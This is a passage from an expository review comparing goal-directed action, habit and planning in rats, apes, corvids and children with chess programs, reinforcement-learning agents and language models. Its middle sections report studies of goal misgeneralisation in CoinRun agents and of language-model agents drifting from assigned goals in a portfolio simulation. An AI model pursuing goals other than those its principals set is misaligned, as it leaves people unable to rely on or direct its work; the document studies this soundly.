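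To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. An injection made eight rats ill straight afterwards. Another eight received it six hours later, when they should no longer have connected the illness with the sucrose. The next day, without rewards, the rats injected straight after training performed the second action less than the other rats did, but the first action just as much. In a further experiment, every rat fell ill straight after training, and half then tasted sucrose again. This tasting reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that actions just before the food are partly reactions to the prospect of food, while earlier ones depend on a value the rat has learned by tasting. If they are right, a drop in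 lever pressing is better evidence of goal-directed action than a drop in visits to the food dish.

### Learning a maze without reward

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had already found in 1930 that rats learn where their actions lead even without a reward. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the times of their three groups of hungry rats in a maze: one that always found food at the end, one that never did, and one that found it only from day 11. Each rat had one run a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and by day 12 the third group was doing as well as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food but had not used what they knew until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

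A learner using the model-free rule above would not have caught up so fast. After ten days without reward, all its stored values would be 0. The food on day 11 would raise the value of only the last turn, the run on day 12 would raise the value of the turn before that, and so on back through the maze. Some model-free methods pass a reward back along the whole route at once, but they also strengthen any wrong turns the rat made on that run. A learner that already has a model of the maze only has to add the food's location.

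### How practice makes habits, and whether it does so in people

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) summarise the standard finding that rats work less for food they no longer want after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after extensive training. On the usual explanation, each rewarded repetition strengthens a direct link between the box and pressing, until that link controls the behaviour. This can work well in a stable world, where a stored value stays accurate and takes less effort to use than a computed one. The effect is not perfectly reliable even in animals, and *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* cites a study that failed to reproduce it.

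Habits produced by extra training have been much harder to find in people. The one clear success was a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, in which 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. After eating one snack until it no longer appealed, participants with one day of training pressed less for it, while those with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce such habits and failed each time. In one experiment, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist to see whether people would keep pressing for it. Two of the others were attempts to replicate the snack experiment, which two other teams have since also failed to replicate.

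These two later teams also found that most of their participants did not change their pressing much after devaluation, however much training they had. They suggested that the task creates habits within one day, so further training adds little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of those participants still wanted the snack. Participants knew they would not have to eat it during the test, and some may have been saving it for later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost participants money.

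In a study of 107 participants, extra training had no significant effect on how much people adjusted their behavior when an outcome was devalued. A statistical grouping classed 71 people as clearly adjusting and 36 as adjusting less. Of those with three days of training, 40 out of 52 clearly adjusted, compared with 31 out of 55 with one day, which is the opposite of what habit theory predicts. The people who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, and some seem to have misunderstood the instructions, so they may have been pursuing a goal rather than acting out of habit.

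Molinero and colleagues tried contingency degradation instead. In the first of three experiments, 50 people earned coins by pressing a key when a shape appeared. They practiced for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. During practice, a press brought coins with probability 0.6 and waiting brought nothing. In the test, waiting brought coins with probability 0.9, so ΔP fell from 0.6 to −0.3 and pressing became a mistake. People pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during practice and in fewer than 40% during the test, and the extra practice made no difference. The researchers found no effect of overtraining in the other two experiments either.

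People may still form habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people make habitual errors when they have to respond very quickly but respond correctly when they have longer to prepare. People who have time to think may be good at overriding habits. But the evidence that practice alone turns goal-directed action into habit is much stronger in rats than in people. The human studies also show that continued responding is evidence of habit only if the experimenter has checked that the reward lost its value for each person.

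### A thermostat and a chess program

Since Dickinson's criteria concern what controls behaviour, researchers can apply them to devices as well as animals. A thermostat only appears to meet the second criterion. Its rule is to switch the heater on when the room is colder than the setting, and turning the dial down stops the heating immediately because it changes that rule. The thermostat fails the first criterion completely, because nothing in it links switching on with warmth. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep it running as the room got colder. This is a more specific reason for denying that thermostats have goals than Hurley's point that they cannot get their task wrong.

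A chess program that searches ahead does better. It has a model of the game, since it can work out which positions follow from each move, and it picks moves by the value of the positions they lead to. Suppose a programmer changes the value of checkmate so that delivering it counts as a loss. In the next game, with no new training, the program will avoid delivering checkmate when its search reaches that outcome. But most searches end before the game does, and the program then relies on an estimate of how good the position is. If it learned those estimates from ordinary chess, as AlphaZero did, they will still favour positions that lead to checkmate. The program would therefore be goal-directed near the end of a game and largely governed by habit in the opening.

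The first criterion is harder for a typical chess program to meet. Rats learn what their actions cause and notice when that changes, whereas the program has the rules built in. If its opponent started moving knights three squares forward, the program would go on planning with the old rules. It acts on knowledge of consequences, but it did not learn this from experience and cannot revise it. The criteria can therefore show that some parts of a system's behaviour depend on a goal and others do not.

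### When the goal and the cue come apart

In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, an agent has to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles skilfully. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward. When the researchers varied the coin's position in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

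Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The term implies that the agent has a goal. But these agents learned by a model-free method, and a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs as a goal of reaching the end. One way to tell the two apart would be to start an agent near the right-hand end and put the exit on its left. Only an agent with the goal should turn round, provided that it can recognise the exit.

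The experiment used small agents trained on one game, so it is weak evidence about how later systems behave. It also shows why researchers need to be careful when they apply Dickinson's tests to machines. An agent in CoinRun sees nothing that indicates what a coin is worth, so it cannot adjust to a devaluation until it has experienced one. But a programmer could display the coin's current worth on the screen and vary it throughout training. A model-free agent could then learn one response for valuable coins and another for worthless ones, and would pass a devaluation test without using a model of consequences. For a system with very broad training, the test is only informative if the system has not encountered that combination of action and outcome before.

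### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness differently, as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate this from ability, since a model can fail at a task simply because the task is too hard for it. Their score is:

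GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

In one task, a language-model agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement contains random error. The researchers first test separately how accurately the model estimates one block's height. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that accurately while building. Suppose that, averaged over many attempts, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's towers reach 16.5 cm. The model's score is its gain over random choice, 1.5 cm, divided by the predicted gain, 2 cm, which is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

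Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially on tasks that required gathering information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but often took too few measurements when it was the first step in building something. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. All eight models are now several generations old, and the researchers could not systematically test the reasoning models of the time because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, although the method still applies.

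The method tests neither of Dickinson's criteria. A rat that rapidly presses a lever out of habit, for food that happens to be good, would score close to 1 because it is making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another measure they tried, which counts how many times a model measures a block before answering. Language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect a loop rather than persistence.

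Later work is closer to animal research because it changes the situation around the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered an agent's environment in controlled ways. Changes that left the task equally difficult made little difference to the agent, and it coped with goals that were only a means to something else. But irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. This is some evidence that the agent was responding to cues rather than outcomes, though people and rats are distractible too. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after it reasoned about what to do.

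*Technical Report* (2025), a study of how language-model agents drift from their goals, includes simulations in which the goal changes partway through. The agents managed stock portfolios and could aim for profit or low emissions. At the end, the researchers examined what each agent stated as its goal. When goal switching was the only pressure on the agents, those that had drifted nearly always described a mixture of the two goals, and only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal instead. However, an agent's stated goal may differ from what controls its trades, and changing an instruction is not quite the same as devaluing a reward.

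There seems to be no published outcome-devaluation test of a language-model agent, but one would not be hard to design. An agent could earn red tokens by one action and blue tokens by another over many turns, and then receive a message that blue tokens are now worthless, which mentions neither action. It would then choose between the actions without seeing the results. In a control condition, the red tokens would lose their value instead. Current models would probably pass, because the whole history would be in their input and they would only have to combine two statements. Passing would meet Dickinson's criteria within a single conversation, leaving aside whether a goal that comes from an instruction is the agent's own.

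A harder version would build the preference into the model's weights by training it further on the two actions until it chose the blue-token action with no history in its context. Researchers could vary the amount of training, as they do with rats, and check separately that the model registered the tokens' loss of value. If a heavily trained model kept choosing the blue-token action while correctly answering that blue tokens were worthless, it would have a habit in Dickinson's sense.

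## Planning for a need that is not yet present

Planning means choosing an action by working out which later states it and its alternatives would lead to. A model-based learner plans when it computes an action's value from what it predicts will follow. But an animal can prepare for the future without planning. A dog may run to the door when its owner picks up the lead only because walks have often followed the sight of the lead. Such learned anticipation depends on the cue. To distinguish it from planning, a researcher has to change what will happen later while keeping the present cue the same.

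A person who has just had a large lunch can still buy food for dinner, but an animal that will be hungry tomorrow may prepare for that hunger only because it is hungry today. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis as the claim that only humans can override a current desire to satisfy one they may have later. Most of the experiments below test whether animals prepare for a later event, but few test whether they prepare for a later need.

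### The spoon test

The psychologist Endel Tulving based his test of foresight on an Estonian children's story, quoted in *Children's mental time travel into the future*. A girl dreams of a birthday party with chocolate pudding, which she can't eat because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. In an equivalent test for animals, the animal encounters a problem it lacks the means to solve. To pass, it must later, in another place, choose and keep the object that will solve the problem. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) reports that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had suggested something similar in the 1920s, with the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another.

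Children usually pass tests of planning for a future need from about the age of four. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) describes an experiment in which children opened a box of stickers with a specially shaped key, and then found a broken key in its place. After 15 minutes of games in another room, they could choose one of four keys to take back to the box. Of the four-year-olds, 65% chose the right key, compared with 29% of the three-year-olds. Guessing would have given 25%. In a similar experiment with a locked treasure chest, three-year-olds did steadily worse as the delay grew from nothing to 30 minutes, so they may have been forgetting the chest rather than failing to think ahead.

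### Apes that kept a tool overnight

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a version of the test to bonobos and orangutans. The apes first learned to get food from an apparatus by inserting a tube. According to Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, this training took at least 11 trials. In the test, an ape could see the baited apparatus but not reach it. It had five minutes with two suitable tools and six unsuitable objects, so an ape choosing at random would pick a suitable tool 25% of the time. The experimenters then sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in, and it could now reach the apparatus.

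To succeed, the ape had to take a suitable tool out and bring it back. Scarf and colleagues list the scores of six apes, each tested 16 times. An orangutan called Dokana succeeded 15 times, while the other five succeeded between two and seven times. Scarf and colleagues estimate that an ape acting at random would succeed on about one trial in eight, because it would have to pick a suitable tool and then happen to carry it. After they corrected for the number of animals compared, three of the six did reliably better than chance.

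Mulcahy and Call then extended the delay to 14 hours for Dokana and a bonobo called Kuno. Kuno brought back the right tool on eight of 12 trials, and Dokana on more than half of hers, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. Seeing the apparatus might have prompted the apes' choices in these experiments, so Mulcahy and Call removed it from view in a third experiment, which used a hook as the tool and a one-hour delay. The apes still chose the hook and returned with it more often than chance.

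The most important experiment controlled for the possibility that apes carried a tool only because training had linked it with food and made it attractive. Mulcahy and Call trained two new apes with the hook, but in the test they gave an ape food for returning with the hook, without any need to use it. If attraction to the hook explained the earlier successes, these apes should have carried it too, but they did so on only two of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the other apes had saved tools because they expected to need them.

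Other studies suggest that great apes can pass the test, though many do not. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan chose a plastic hose for sucking up fruit soup, and brought it back 70 minutes later on 79% to 86% of trials, although they couldn't see the soup when they chose. They did about as well when one of the alternatives was a grape. But in a study of ten chimpanzees by Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck, only three ever succeeded in 17 trials, and none of six long-tailed macaques succeeded with a delay of five minutes.

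### Ravens that kept a stone or a token

Ravens store food, so a raven that prepares for later might be using an ability that evolved only for storing. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tried to avoid this problem with two tasks that ravens do not face in the wild. In one, a raven dropped a stone into an apparatus to release food, and in the other, it traded a bottle cap to a person for food. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task.

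The ravens had five training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. They could also learn that certain other objects were useless. Before the first test, each bird either saw the baited apparatus when the bird had no stone, or met a person who asked for a bottle cap when the bird had none. An hour later, in a different place, the bird could choose one object from a tray with the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person arrived 15 minutes later. Each raven had 14 trials with the stone and 12 with the bottle cap, and in each bottle-cap trial it chose from three trays in a row.

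| Delay before use | Food on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

After choosing an object, the ravens still had to use or exchange it. With the 15-minute delay and no food on the tray, they used 43 of the 50 stones and exchanged 111 of the 143 caps. One female invented a way to open the apparatus without a stone, so the experimenters excluded her from the later stone tests.

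The third and fourth rows come from trials in which the tray also held a piece of food. The ravens took this food every time when there was no stone or cap to choose. But they gave it up about three-quarters of the time to earn better food later, and every time when there was no delay. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that this difference rules out a simple attraction to the stone or cap, since that attraction should have been the same with or without a delay. They also point out that the ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials, one for each of the four birds in each task. Guessing among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts.

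The calculation rules out guessing but not earlier learning, since these birds had already received food up to 35 times for using the same stone and cap. They had never saved an object for later, but the earlier rewards gave them a strong reason to prefer the useful one.

### How a tool could become valuable

Lind, a zoologist at Stockholm University, asked whether that preference would be enough. His answer relies on conditioned reinforcement, which animal trainers use. If a rabbit hears a click before each piece of food, the click becomes rewarding too, and the rabbit will later learn to do things that produce only the click.

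Lind's model stores two kinds of value. One, written v, is the value of performing a behaviour B towards a stimulus S. The other, written w, is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. When behaviour B in the presence of S leads to a new stimulus S′, both change:

Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is positive for food and zero for a stone, and w(S′) is the value it has acquired. As before, α is the learning rate. The animal then chooses among behaviours with probabilities that depend on their values:

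Pr(S→B) = exp[βv(S→B)] / Σ exp[βv(S→B′)]

The sum runs over all available behaviours. When β is zero, the animal chooses at random, and when β is large, it nearly always chooses the behaviour with the highest value. The model does not predict which stimulus will come next, so it is not a model-based learner.

Lind set α to 0.2, β to 1 and the value of the main food reward to 6. Every v started at 1, and most behaviours had a cost of 0.1. An animal had to learn this sequence: see the tool, take it, see the apparatus, use the tool, get food. We can work out the first few updates by hand if we ignore the cost and assume every w starts at 0.

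On the first training trial, taking the tool leads only to the sight of the apparatus, which has no value yet. The value of taking the tool therefore changes by 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2, from 1 to 0.8, while the tool's own value stays at 0. Using the tool leads to food, so the value of using it rises by 0.2 × (6 − 1) = 1, from 1 to 2, and the apparatus gains a value of 0.2 × (6 − 0) = 1.2.

On the second trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that is now worth 1.2. The value of taking it rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.08, and the tool itself gains its first value, 0.2 × (1.2 − 0) = 0.24. The value of the food has now reached the tool, two steps back. Further trials continue the process:

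| Trials completed | Value of apparatus | Value of tool | Value of taking tool | Value of taking tool, if stimuli cannot gain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that has only the v equation, without w. In that model, an animal never learns to take the tool, because taking it brings no immediate food. Lind also ran this version, and its results matched neither the apes nor the ravens. Lind thinks many researchers who rule out associative learning have only this simpler kind in mind.

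The arithmetic also suggests why training matters so much. Suppose an animal has had five rewarded trials with the tool and five unrewarded experiences with each of three useless objects, and now chooses among the four. The value of taking the tool is 1.90 and that of taking each useless object has fallen to 0.33, so the choice rule gives the tool a probability of about 62%. If the animal has never handled the useless objects, their values are still 1 and the probability is about 45%. After 35 rewarded trials, as with the ravens' bottle caps, and the same five experiences with each useless object, the probability is about 99%. The ravens chose the cap on 143 of 144 occasions.

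Lind simulated 500 animals for each experiment, following the published training and tests. His full model chose the useful objects well above chance from the start, and it did better with the ravens' procedure than with the apes', as the real animals had. Lind attributes this difference to the ravens' longer training and their experience with useless objects. The model could handle long delays because learned values are lasting memories, just as a dog remembers overnight that putting its toys in a basket earns food. The animals in both studies also kept earning food by using the right object after the delay, so its value stayed high.

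The model also explains the ravens' restraint, since a stone that has gained enough value is worth more than a small piece of food. Without the delay, every correct choice could lead straight to a reward, and the simulated birds chose almost perfectly, as the real ones did. Lind points out that this was also the ravens' last experiment, so by then they had earned food with these objects many times.

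### Where the simulation fits badly

The worst match is with the apes' control experiment. The simulated apes brought back the hook more often than the real ones, which did so on only two of 16 trials. Lind replies that he could reduce the gap by giving the behaviour a higher cost, and that the real apes may have found the connection between carrying a hook and getting food obscure. Both points are reasonable, but Mulcahy and Call designed this experiment to distinguish attraction to a tool from planning, so it is the most important test of an associative model. Adjusting the model after seeing the result adds little support for it. The experiment is also not much evidence for planning, because it consisted of only 16 trials with new apes.

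Lind's model also overestimates the ravens' restraint. In his simulation of the bottle-cap task, the birds had almost no chance of taking the small piece of food instead of the cap. The real ravens took the food on 15 of 56 trials when they faced a 15-minute delay. The model correctly predicted that performance would fall, but it badly underestimated how far. Lind acknowledges that performance fell further in the real birds, but he still counts their restraint as a success for the model. He also had to guess how much the ravens valued each kind of food, because Kabadayi and Osvath had not measured it.

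Osvath and Persson had already made a different argument against associative explanations. Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees extensively to exchange a particular object for food, yet the chimpanzees did not collect it when the exchange would take place an hour later. If apes gather whatever has earned the most food, they should have collected it. Osvath and Persson repeated the task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans and found that both species could make the delayed exchange. These apes had needed only 5 to 14 training trials before they were ready to be tested on what they had learned. Scarf and colleagues add that macaques are good at associative learning but failed the spoon test completely.

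These failures count against the idea that training alone guarantees success, but they don't show that the successful animals planned. Lind expects species to differ in curiosity, attention and motivation even if they learn in the same way, and differences in any of these could keep an animal from picking up an object or carrying it between rooms. He concludes only that associative learning has not been ruled out as an explanation for the results of these two studies. The simulation supports that conclusion, but not the stronger one that apes and ravens do not plan.

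### Crows that chose between useful tools

An animal might choose a tool only because it is the most valuable object on the tray. An experiment can control for this by offering several valuable tools and varying which one will be useful. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) used this design. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about whether animals plan, registered the design before running the experiment.

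Crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a dispenser. They then learned a sequence of events with the tube. A crow saw the baited apparatus for one minute and moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could return to the apparatus. In some training trials the tube held meat, and the crow's best choice was the stick. In others the tube held only apple and there was meat among the five objects, so the best choice was to take the meat straight away.

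In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform on half the trials and with the dispenser on the other half. The five objects were a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. The stone was right on some trials and wrong on others, and the stick, which had earned the most food in the recent training, was always wrong. Of the nine crows that began the study, four learned enough to reach the test. They chose correctly on nine, seven, seven and three of their ten trials. A crow guessing at random would get seven or more of the ten right less than once in a thousand such tests.

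The crows never took the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis as if there had been only three objects. The same three crows still did better than chance. The crows changed tools according to what they had seen, so a single fixed value for each tool cannot explain their choices, though it could explain the ravens'.

A simpler explanation is that each crow relied on what it had learned in training about which tool went with which apparatus. It could have remembered seeing the platform and picked the stone because the two went together, without considering what would happen ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely exclude associative learning, and suggest an experiment in which the experimenter visibly removes or destroys the apparatus after the crow has seen it. A crow that matches tools to remembered apparatus will still take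 the stone, but one that considers whether the stone will be useful should take the apple.

Results from the standard spoon test need the same caution when the subjects are people. Boeckle and colleagues describe a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both been useful before. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember which problem they had seen. Some younger children who pass the standard test may therefore be choosing an object because it is attractive, rather than planning ahead.

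### Jays and tomorrow's hunger

The apes, ravens and crows all worked for food they would presumably have liked to eat when they made their choice, so they may have been acting on a present desire while preparing for a later event. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports the view that ruling out such a desire is the greatest challenge in testing animals for foresight.

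Studies of jays come closer to testing this. In an experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues, scrub-jays learned that in certain places they would get no food in the morning. When they later had food to store, they put more of it in those places. Other experiments use specific satiety, the loss of interest in a food after eating a lot of it. A jay that has just eaten its fill of one food should prefer to store another, unless it anticipates wanting the first food again when it returns. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* cites Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton's work with Eurasian jays as evidence that the birds can plan for needs that conflict with their current ones.

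These experiments do test planning for a future need, but they rely on food storing, for which jays may have special inherited tendencies. A jay could also have learned to connect a place with hunger and stored food there for that reason, without imagining the next morning. Computer models that only link places and times with states such as hunger have matched the behaviour of food-storing birds. Lind's simulation does not settle the question, because his model has no changing motives and he leaves food storing outside its scope.

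Not every study has found evidence of planning. Canada jays did not store food in the places where they could expect to go hungry, although they are a different species, so this does not refute the scrub-jay result. Davies and Clayton also cite a failed replication among these studies of future needs. In related tests, squirrel monkeys appeared to act for a future need, while rhesus macaques and rats did not. Davies and Clayton consider the evidence from crows and jays the strongest for planning in animals, but they describe the whole subject as highly controversial. Clayton helped run several of these studies, including the one with New Caledonian crows.

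### Planning problems for language models

Lind begins his paper with the puzzle that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while researchers who study animal behaviour dismiss it as too simple to explain how ravens behave. But the programs he cites also search ahead through possible moves. They learn by trial and error which positions are good, then use what they have learned to plan. Their success is therefore not evidence that learning could do as well without planning.

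Language models are a harder case, since nobody gives them a search procedure. PlanBench, a set of planning problems by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, tests them on tasks such as Blocksworld, in which the model must rearrange stacked blocks into a given arrangement, moving one block at a time. A program checks whether each plan would work. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words but kept the rules the same, GPT-4's score fell close to zero. A conventional planning program would be unaffected, because it uses only the rules. The drop suggests that GPT-4 was drawing on familiar text about blocks.

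Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. But it solved fewer than a quarter of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested models on problems from an international planning competition instead of PlanBench, and found that GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. Renaming still lowered the language models' scores, but by less than in earlier studies. All these models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a lower limit on what current models can do.

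Planning problems such as Blocksworld test whether a system can work out a sequence of steps when asked. In the spoon test, nobody tells the animal that there is something to prepare for. Solving Blocksworld therefore does not show that a model would pick up a useful object for a problem it had met earlier and might meet again.

### Looking at the plan itself

Researchers can look for evidence of a plan inside a neural network as well as in its behaviour. Some of the best work on this uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by trial and error. They gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure, but its design let it process each position several times before moving.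 It solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to process the first position. This is what one would expect of a system that plans, but it is still only behavioural evidence.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) then examined the internal activity of a network with this design. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on this activity to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions mapped the route the network was going to take. The longer the network processed a position, the more accurate the routes became, and the network replaced routes that would not work.

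A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity to represent a different route. The agent often followed that route instead. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone that the internal route was guiding the agent's moves, as a plan would.

The result also complicates the dispute about ravens. This network learned by trial and error with rewards, and no one built planning into it, yet it seems to choose moves by working out where they lead. How an animal acquired an ability is therefore a separate question from how it makes a particular choice. Lind acknowledges that his model, which also learns from rewards, cannot simulate outcomes, but other systems that learn from rewards apparently can. Evidence that a raven learned about stones by association would not show whether it uses what it learned to plan.

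Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that writes one token at a time, planned a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led to that word, although it did not rhyme.

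The model had therefore chosen the line's last word in advance and picked earlier words to lead to it. The plan covered only one line, and rhyming verse gives a model a lot of practice in preparing for the last word. The experiment is evidence of planning in one old model on one kind of task, and does not measure how far ahead current models plan.

Researchers can sometimes look for plans inside an animal too. Davies and Clayton describe rats that received a mild shock in one part of a track. When the rats approached the shock zone again, hippocampal cells that represent places fired in sequence, tracing the path from the rat's position to the zone, and the rats avoided it. Such recordings suggest that rats represent where they might go next. But the raven tests recorded only what the birds chose and used. No one could read a raven's expectation about the apparatus, replace it with an expectation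 about the person who exchanged food for bottle caps, and see whether the bird put down the stone.

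## Hidden objects, detours and tools

A fox hunting a vole that has run under a log has to act as if the vole is still there, although the fox can see only the log. This requires object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. If there is a fence in between, the fox may also need detour behaviour, which is reaching a goal by going around an obstacle, even when this means moving away from the goal at first. Tool use is moving a loose object to change the position or state of something else or of the user. Comparative psychologists test these three abilities separately.

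### Chicks, ravens and crows

In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara tested object permanence in newly hatched chicks, without the moving container that distracts dogs. They raised each chick alone with a small object, and the chick became attached to it as it would to a hen. The chick first learned to rejoin its object after watching it go behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the chick did not see where the object went and faced two different screens. One could have hidden the object, but the other was too low or too narrow.

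The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have hidden the object. If they had forgotten the object, they would have had no reason to search. They also seem to have remembered its size, since knowing only that it was behind a screen would have given them no reason to prefer either one. Chicks that had never touched their object did equally well, so they had not learned its size by handling it.

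A common detour test uses a cylinder lying on its side, with its open ends to the animal's left and right. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent one, so the food is visible straight ahead. The animal passes a trial if it goes to an open end without first bumping into the front. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results from 567 animals of 36 species on this task and another test of self-control. Great apes did best. Two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did as well as apes on the cylinder task.

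Animals may fail because they lack self-control or because they have never encountered a transparent wall. Jayden van Horik and colleagues reported in 2018 that pheasants did better on one transparent obstacle if they already had experience with another. Inexperience could also explain a program's failure if its training included few transparent walls.

One of the best-known tests of tool use comes from Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher. Food floats in a tube of water, too low for the bird to reach, and the bird can raise it by dropping in stones. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2014) tested New Caledonian crows that had learned to drop stones into a tube. Each test offered two options, only one of which worked well. The crows preferred water to sand, objects that sink to objects that float, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. They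 failed when the tubes differed in width, and when a hidden connection in a U-shaped apparatus made stones dropped into one tube raise the water in another.

These results suggest that crows know a good deal about how objects behave in water, but the birds could also be learning during the task, because each useful stone brings the food a little closer and so could reward the crow for dropping it. In 2017, Stefano Ghirlanda and Lind, whose simulation of ravens appeared earlier, reanalysed the published experiments of this kind. They found good evidence that birds learned by trial and error during many of the tasks, but evidence that they preferred the useful option from the start in only a few. They concluded that the experiments had not yet shown causal understanding.

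The crows' failure with the U-shaped apparatus is harder to interpret. The right choice brought food closer there too, so learning from reward alone might have been enough to master it. The failure could mean that crows expect water to rise where the stone falls. It could also mean that birds learn slowly when the effect of an action appears somewhere else, which would not show knowledge about water.

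### Köhler's apes and Epstein's pigeons

Psychologists have long disagreed about what happens when an animal solves a tool problem suddenly. Köhler studied this in chimpanzees on Tenerife in the 1910s. In one experiment he hung a banana out of reach in a room with a wooden box in it. The chimpanzees jumped for the fruit but couldn't reach it. One of them, Sultan, gave up and paced about, then stopped at the box, moved it towards the banana, climbed up and jumped. He did this within seconds of stopping at the box, about five minutes after Köhler hung the fruit.

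Köhler called this insight. On his account, the animal grasps how the parts of the situation fit together, then carries out the solution in one smooth sequence that is clearly different from its earlier attempts. He contrasted this with the trial and error that Edward Thorndike had described in cats, which gradually escaped from a box faster as they repeated whatever had worked.

Sultan's use of boxes is hard to interpret because nobody had a full record of what he had done with them before. In 1945 Herbert Birch reported that most of his young chimpanzees could not rake in food with a stick at first, but could do so easily after three days of playing with sticks. They had apparently learned something they needed from the play, even though it had not included the problem itself.

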